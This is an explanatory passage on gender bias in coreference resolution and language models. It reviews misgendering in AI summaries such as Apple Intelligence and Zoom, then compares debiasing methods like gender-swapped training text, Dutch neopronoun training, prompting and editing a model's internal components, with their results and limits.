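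These extra errors make up 2.2% of the data. That figure includes the plural "journalists" and the male hunter, so the share of rewrites that changed a couple must be smaller. But most of the texts aren't about couples, and the rate among those that are, which *ProText* doesn't report, could be much higher.

Kotek, who led this study and the 2023 test of chat models described earlier, writes that models have become less likely to misgender people but much more likely to assign a gender to someone described without one. The study can't show a change over time, because it tested two models from the same period. Newer models have since replaced both. Kotek expects tests of more models and prompts to give the same result, but two prompts that ask for a change of style may lead models to invent more than a request for a plain summary would.

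### Inferring "she" from "Mrs"

In *ProText*, titles and family words led to more errors than names and occupations did. It suggests that developers have reduced bias mainly for occupations because most tests use occupations. A simpler explanation is that some of these "errors" are reasonable. "Mrs" has lexical gender, so a reader who sees "Mrs Thompson" with no pronoun will normally continue with "she". The scoring rules treat this the same as adding "she" after "nurse". Kotek accepts that titles and family words may be more strongly associated with gender than occupations are. The higher error rate for titles is therefore weak evidence that developers have neglected them.

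This defence doesn't work when the text gives a different pronoun. In one message, the writer says that Mrs Thompson has the plans sorted and "they've been on top of everything". GPT-4o wrote that "she has meticulously managed all details", although it kept "they" in a quotation from a colleague. The writer's choice of pronoun is more specific evidence than the title, so the model replaced information with a guess. "They" may be rare after "Mrs", and a reader might take it to mean Thompson's whole team, but the model could have left the question open by keeping "they" or repeating the name.

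The defence is also weak for nurses and social workers, where the only evidence for "she" is a base rate. Unlike a coreference system choosing between two people, a program that rewrites a text can avoid guessing by repeating "the social worker".

### Cases in products that people use

There are few documented cases in deployed products. The largest study concerns Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications, messages and emails. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 70,000 texts, each with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of the summaries, the model linked the pronoun to one of them, and 67% of those links followed gender stereotypes. About 52% of all the summaries therefore contained a stereotyped guess, 25% went against the stereotype, and 23% kept the ambiguity.

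The same audit included 900 ambiguous texts about characteristics such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. Of the model's summaries of these texts, 15% contained an invented connection, and 72% of those connections fitted a stereotype. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* includes an example in which the original text does not specify which of two clients tested positive. The summary attributes the positive result to the gay client, and someone who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

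AI Forensics wrote the texts itself and used the access Apple gives developers. AppleInsider regards this as the audit's main weakness, because real messages may rarely contain such ambiguous pronouns. The audit shows how a widely used model behaves, but not how many people have received a wrong summary.

In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-4o summarize artificial meeting transcripts, and native speakers of 27 languages judged the summaries. Without special instructions, 70% of the summaries assumed a gender that the transcript didn't give, and 26% got a stated gender wrong. The 26% rate is far above the 5% in *ProText*. This could be because the meetings had several participants, some of them non-binary or genderfluid, or because many of the languages mark gender more often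 than English does.

Results like these don't directly show how often people are harmed. In *Agree to Disagree?*, models' probabilities and their written answers gave conflicting results on misgendering in 20.2% of cases. The paper also cites research in which artificial tests for bias didn't predict how biased models were in longer texts such as stories.

The remaining evidence is individual complaints. In *AI companion misgendering attendees*, a 2024 discussion on Zoom's user forum, a company representative explained that meeting summaries should use the pronouns in a person's profile, and that the language model chooses them if the profile has none. Two users replied that they had set their pronouns and the summaries still misgendered them. One called this distressing because other people regularly receive the summaries. Sitaram and colleagues cite research that links continuous misgendering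 to depression and suicidality, but that research covers misgendering in people's lives in general, so it can't show how much meeting summaries contribute to the harm.

Some errors involve a person's gender rather than a pronoun's antecedent. *AI Companion has the wrong gender for someone in the meeting* (Reckstarr, 2025) describes a man who was called "she" after Zoom's software added "-le" to his name. Parabol, which makes software for team meetings, apologised to a user called Robin after its summary feature, built on ChatGPT 3.5, treated Robin as a man.

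Gender-neutral summaries also draw complaints. In *Pronouns in Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summary*, a user objects to them because none of their clients are non-binary, so the user has to change every "they" by hand before sending the document. This is extra work, but the user knows the clients' pronouns and can correct the text, while someone who first learns of a summary after colleagues have read it can't stop them from seeing a wrong pronoun.

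No published case appears to show that anyone lost a job, a home or a place in a ranking because software linked a pronoun to the wrong person. This is only weak evidence that such harm doesn't happen. A person can spot a wrong pronoun in a meeting summary and complain, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to see the data the employer's software extracted.

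## Ways to reduce the bias and how well they work

The first methods for reducing bias changed the material that coreference systems learn from. Zhao and colleagues tried three such methods in 2018 and retrained two systems. Retraining a large language model takes far more time and computing power, so most newer methods change the prompt, add a short round of training, or alter a few internal components of an already trained model.

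### Swapping gender in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training documents in which the men have become women and the women men. This is how it works on an invented sentence, "The manager said that he had called his mother, Ruth Hill":

1. Replace the names with codes: "The manager said that he had called his mother, E1 E2."
2. Swap the gendered words: "The manager said that she had called her father, E1 E2."
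3. Copy the annotators' links, so that "the manager" is the antecedent of "he" in one version and of "she" in the other, and train the system on both.

Without the first step, the second version would contain a father called Ruth. In the second step, "her" becomes either "his" or "him", and Zhao and colleagues used the word's part of speech to choose.

Men with job titles outnumber women with job titles by eight to one in OntoNotes, according to the rough estimate given earlier. The swapped copy reverses this ratio, so the numbers are equal across both versions and a job title no longer helps to predict the pronoun. The word "mother" still does, because the swap changes "mother" and "she" together.

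Zhao and colleagues also changed two resources built from other text. In Bergsma and Lin's noun list, they balanced the masculine and feminine counts for every noun. In the earlier example of a manager and a customer, this would raise the expected share of women among managers from 5.18% to 50%. The probability that "she" is the manager would then be 70%, which is what the context alone supports. But balancing every noun also removes useful information, such as the fact that a mother is a woman, which the system then has to learn from the annotated documents.

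The other resource was the word vectors, which they replaced with debiased ones. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) summarises the method. It compares the vectors for pairs like "he" and "she", finds the main direction in which they differ, and removes that direction from other words. If *g* is the gender direction, with a length of 1, a word's vector *v* becomes

v′ = v − (v · g) g

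If vectors had only two numbers and the second one measured gender, "nurse" might change from (3, 4) to (3, 0).

### Results of the retraining

These are the results on the test half of WinoBias, in F1, with all three repairs combined:

| System | Sentence type | Average before | Average after | Bias gap before | Bias gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 27.2 | 2.1 |
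| | 2 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 11.3 | 0.4 |
| Feature-based | 1 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| | 2 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 10.7 | 0.6 |

None of the remaining gaps is statistically significant. Scores on ordinary text dropped only slightly, from 67.2 to 66.5 on OntoNotes for the neural system and from 64.0 to 63.6 for the feature-based system.

On the type 1 sentences, though, the retraining made the neural system fairer to people in atypical jobs but no more accurate overall. Its score rose by 12.6 points on the anti-stereotypical sentences and fell by 12.5 points on the pro-stereotypical ones, so the average stayed at 61.3. By the rough calculation used earlier for WinoBias, it still solved about 23% of the type 1 sentences, but it followed the stereotype in 2% instead of 27% and guessed at random in 75% instead of 50%.

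On type 2 sentences, the neural system's gap closed almost entirely because it made more mistakes on the pro-stereotypical ones, where its score fell from 88.6 to 78.4. The feature-based system's score rose by almost 12 points on anti-stereotypical sentences and by 1.5 on pro-stereotypical ones, perhaps because it gave more weight to grammar once gender became less useful.

On the development half, the neural system had a type 1 gap of 21.3 points when only the names were replaced. Adding debiased vectors reduced the gap to 7.9, adding swapped text reduced it to 5.9, and adding both reduced it to 1.1. For the feature-based system, balancing the noun list cut the gap from 9.1 to 0.2, while swapped text alone left it at 7.7, so the list seems to have caused most of that system's stereotyping on these sentences. Replacing the names lowered the neural system's OntoNotes score from 67.7 to 66.4,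 and the other repairs lowered it by only a further 0.1.

Changing the training text can also reduce bias in language models. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from early versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They found documents in the next stretch of training text that mentioned an occupation the model stereotyped, changed the stereotypical pronouns to those of the other gender, and retrained the models on that stretch. The WinoBias gap shrank in both models compared with retraining on the unaltered text.

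This is direct evidence that pronouns in the training text cause some of the bias. The method is less useful as a repair, because the experiment covered only a short stretch of early training, and months of further training on unaltered text could bring the stereotype back. The researchers also changed pronouns throughout the document, whether or not they referred to the person with the occupation.

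### Training a Dutch system on new pronouns

Swapping "he" and "she" doesn't teach a system any other pronoun. *Transforming Dutch* (van Boven, Du and Nguyen, 2024) adapts the method for *hen* and *die*, two gender-neutral pronouns that came into use for non-binary people in the Netherlands around 2016. *Hen* was already the plural "them", and *die* usually means "that" or "which".

The researchers trained a neural system on SoNaR-1, a collection of 861 Dutch documents. In this collection, 79.1% of third-person pronouns are masculine, and *hen* and *die* never refer to a single person. For the test, they made four versions of the documents, each using one pronoun for everyone: *hij* ("he"), *zij* ("she"), *hen* or *die*. They replaced names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as *moeder* ("mother") with *ouder* ("parent"). About 1.5% of the replacements they checked were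 wrong. For example, "his wife" became "his person" because *vrouw* means both "woman" and "wife".

To measure pronouns separately from other mentions, the researchers introduced a pronoun score:

pronoun score = 100% × (pronouns with at least one correct antecedent in their predicted cluster) / (all third-person singular pronouns)

In one example, Raven enters the kitchen and "they" ask "their" roommate a question. If a system links "their" to Raven but misses "they", the pronoun score is 50%, while the LEA score is still 86%. However, a system that put every mention in a single cluster would get a pronoun score of almost 100%, so the pronoun score is only useful alongside LEA.

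| Version of the system | *hij* | *zij* | *hen* | *die* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% |
| Trained from scratch on augmented text | 86.9% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Original, trained further on augmented text | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Original, trained further on grammatical tags | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% |

The original system's pronoun score was 31 points lower for *die* than for *hij*, but its LEA score was only 3 points lower. The Danish system could have had a similar problem even though its CoNLL score barely changed.

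The augmented text used *hen* in half of the documents and *die* in the other half. Further training on it brought all four pronouns to about 90%. Some of the improvement may come from practice with coded names and neutral nouns, which also appear in the test. But *hij* gained only 2 points, compared with 14 for *hen* and 32 for *die*, so most of the improvement must come from practice with the new pronouns. LEA fell by 0.58 points on the original test documents, where *hen* and *die* have their older meanings, so the system does not seem to have become much worse at recognising those meanings.

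Van Boven and colleagues also tried replacing every third-person pronoun with a tag for its grammatical role, such as "subject" or "possessive". They hoped the system would then treat any word in that position as a pronoun. This failed, possibly because the system learned to recognise the tags themselves, which never appear in real text.

Even a very small amount of augmented text improved the scores. In a separate run with slightly different starting scores, seven documents raised the score for *hen* from 78.8% to 85.1% and the score for *die* from 65.8% to 78.4%. Thirty documents raised them to 87.3% and 83.7%.

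The training did little for pronouns the system had never seen. On another version of the test, with six Dutch neopronouns including *zhij* and *zem*, the original system scored 46.7% and the best debiased one 53.4%. Each new pronoun needs its own examples, but again only a few. With three documents for a neopronoun, the average score rose from 49.7% to 67.3%, and with 15 it reached 84.5%.

### Further training for language models

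Similar training can make a language model overuse "they". Bartl and colleagues examined versions of GPT-2 trained further on English text in which neutral words had replaced gendered ones and "they" had replaced "he" and "she". These models preferred "they" even when the text had already indicated the person's gender. After neutral nouns, the models still gave masculine words the highest probability, so the training had not removed the association between people in general and men. The Dutch system avoided overusing neutral pronouns, because its scores for *hij* and *zij* did not fall.

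Other training methods may have no effect. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto-Debias, among other methods, on WinoBias sentences with the pronoun missing, and measured how much more often a model chose the stereotypical pronoun than the other one. Auto-Debias reduced this gap from 25.3 to 23.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it from 91.4 to 92.9 in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

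### Asking the model to be fair

Anyone can change a prompt, even if the model's parameters are secret. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of prompt on WinoBias. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy covers only sentences in which grammar determines the referent. Selection bias, which also covers ambiguous sentences, is the absolute difference between how often the model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is masculine and when it is feminine, averaged over all 40 occupations.

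| Change to the prompt | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | Bias gap | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 91.5% | 6.9 | 27.8 |
| Add a debiasing instruction | 98.5% | 89.8% | 8.7 | 25.8 |
| Ask the model to revise its answer | 98.3% | 88.8% | 9.4 | 29.6 |
| Ask first with neutral placeholders | 91.4% | 89.3% | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| State a reversed stereotype with "all" | 80.5% | 95.4% | −14.9 | 18.1 |
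| State a reversed stereotype with "most" | 95.4% | 96.6% | −1.2 | 9.3 |

Giving the model an instruction and asking it to reconsider both widened the bias gap. Asking first with placeholders narrowed the gap, but only because the model made more mistakes on both kinds of sentence. The placeholder method did greatly reduce stereotyped choices in ambiguous sentences. A model can do this by saying that the answer is unknown or by guessing at random, so the lower selection bias doesn't prove that the model noticed the ambiguity.

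A prompt can state a reversed stereotype, such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women". Using "all" instead of "most" overcorrected the bias and made the model much worse at pro-stereotypical sentences. Using "most" worked well on Llama 3 8B. However, this method requires someone to know in advance which stereotypes apply, and to tell the model things that may be false. It also failed on Falcon 40B, which still associated the same occupations with the same genders (a correlation of 0.87 with its original biases). No prompt worked consistently across the four models.

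Adding examples to the prompt also lowered accuracy. With 100 anti-stereotypical examples, Llama 3 8B's selection bias fell to 20.6, but its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.5%. With a mixture that included ambiguous sentences answered "Unknown", selection bias fell to 18.3 and accuracy to 83.1%, probably because the model had learned to answer "Unknown" too readily.

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, averaging the results for gender, nationality and religion. A prompt that made Llama 3.1 review its own answer raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 87.7%, but lowered it from 91.2% to 73.0% on questions where the text did contain the answer.

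Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably reduce bias. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tried this with five open models on four tests in which "unknown" was always the right answer. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 43% to 76% on the BBQ test, but Qwen2.5 32B's fell from 78% to 69% on the StereoSet test.

Pearman and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict a model's answer from its internal state. The classifiers usually succeeded with or without the reasoning, which the researchers take as a sign that the bias remained. This is weak evidence, because a model's internal state must contain information about the answer it is going to give, whether or not that answer is biased.

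### Editing a model's internal components

If researchers can find the components of a model that produce a stereotype, they may be able to change only those components. But the earlier experiments on pronoun fidelity suggest that a model's stereotypes overlap with its memory of the pronouns given in a text, which would make this difficult.

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, edited four small, older models. The method ranks attention heads by how strongly they respond when "he" and "she" change places in WinoBias sentences. For each of the top 20, it finds the four directions in which the head's output changes most, and subtracts them:

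x′ = x − VᵀVx

Here *x* is the head's output and the rows of *V* are the four directions. The operation is the same as for word vectors, but with four directions instead of one. The average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns fell from 46.0 to 19.1 points in BERT and from 15.3 to 9.8 in GPT-2. The models' error in predicting ordinary text rose by at most 7.2%, whereas switching the heads off completely raised it by 35% in GPT-2.

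Jahan removed the directions that distinguish "he" from "she". A model needs some of this information to track that a particular surgeon is "she". The edit could therefore make the model worse at tracking stated pronouns, which Jahan's tests don't cover.

Lin and colleagues edited individual neurons just before the layer that chooses the next word. They looked for words, such as "gentle" and "cheerleader", that made a model predict someone's gender with high confidence. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to that confidence or to differences in what the model wrote about men and women, then set the most influential neurons to fixed values. The better of their two versions cut the gap on the missing-pronoun sentences from 25.3 to 1.0 points in Llama 3.1 and from 91.4 to 3.0 in Llama 3.2. Llama 3.1 lost only about two points of accuracy on the BBQ questions with clear answers.

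An older way of choosing neurons reduced the gap in Llama 3.2 further, to 0.25 points. But the edited model chose something other than the two pronouns 13.4% of the time, which the original model never did. Lin and colleagues regard this as severe damage to the model's language ability.

Neither study tested whether the edited models could identify who a pronoun refers to. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested this in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, using Gemma 2 9B and Winogender. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, each responding to a particular kind of content. They then switched off the features that contributed most when the model assigned genders to occupations.

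Accuracy on Winogender's "gotcha" sentences, in which the stereotype suggests the wrong person, rose from 69.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4%. These figures imply that accuracy on the other sentences with "he" or "she" fell only from about 87% to 85%, so the gap shrank from about 17 points to 5. Unlike the neural system that Zhao and colleagues retrained, this model made fewer errors in total.

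The edit had side effects in Shan and Mueller's other tasks. When the model had to list occupations with a gender for each, its output became much messier. Its assumptions about the education each job requires also moved about a third further from the real figures on the researchers' measure. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* warns that reducing one bias can make others worse, and that most studies don't check for this.

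*Dual Debiasing* (2025) aims to remove stereotypes from a model while keeping factual gender, as in the word "mother". For each direction in the model's internal state, the method estimates how much reflects each, and it keeps the direction if the stereotypical part is small enough. This can only work where the model stores the two separately, and Veloso and Schütze's results suggest that models often don't.

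### Gender information that remains

Removing a gender direction doesn't remove all of a system's information about gender. Shan and Mueller note that Gonen and Goldberg raised this problem of incomplete debiasing in 2019. The vector for "nurse" may no longer point towards "she", but it can still be close to the vectors for "receptionist" and "hairdresser", and a system could learn to treat all three as female. Jahan's experiment fits this objection, because changing the pronoun shifted a head's output in several directions. If gender followed a single direction, the output would always shift in the same way.

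The gender information left in debiased word vectors biases coreference resolution only if the system uses it. When every job appears equally often with men and women in the training documents, using that information does little to improve the system's predictions during training. This may be why debiased vectors and gender-swapped text worked better together than separately. The protection might not last if developers later train the system on ordinary, male-skewed text.

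### People whom swapping leaves out

Swapping men and women in a text treats gender as having two values, so it creates no examples of singular "they" or neopronouns. It also creates no same-sex couples, because a husband and wife become a wife and husband. People who are "he" in one paragraph and "she" in the next remain as rare as before, because the swap only reverses their pronouns.

Other substitutions can fill some of these gaps. Uppunda and colleagues changed "boyfriend" to "girlfriend" or "partner" in reports of violent deaths, and van Boven and colleagues added *hen* and *die* to Dutch documents. But the Dutch documents were originally about men and women, and van Boven and colleagues caution that their system might do less well on texts by or about non-binary people. They also acknowledge that no non-binary or transgender people took an active part in designing the study. They recommend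 creating a Dutch counterpart to GICoref, which would show how much of the improvement carries over to such texts.

### Repairs that fit the test

A repair can close the gap on one test without making a system fairer elsewhere. The risk is greatest when researchers use the same sentences to develop and evaluate the repair. Jahan used WinoBias to choose the attention heads, find the directions to remove and measure the result. On StereoSet, which also covers race and religion, the edited BERT and GPT-2 preferred stereotypes slightly more often than before. Jahan says the results don't show that the models behave more fairly in realistic use.

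Zhao and colleagues' retraining is more convincing in this respect because the swapped text came from OntoNotes and contained no WinoBias sentences. Shan and Mueller likewise chose their features using lists of occupations and tested them on Winogender. But those occupations came from WinoBias and overlap with Winogender's, so the test doesn't show whether the repair works for other occupations.

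A repaired model could also do worse on real writing than on the tests, since English learners' mistakes widened the WinoBias gap in all five unrepaired models that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* warns that WinoBias may be in a language model's training data. If it is, a small gap after a repair could partly reflect memorisation.
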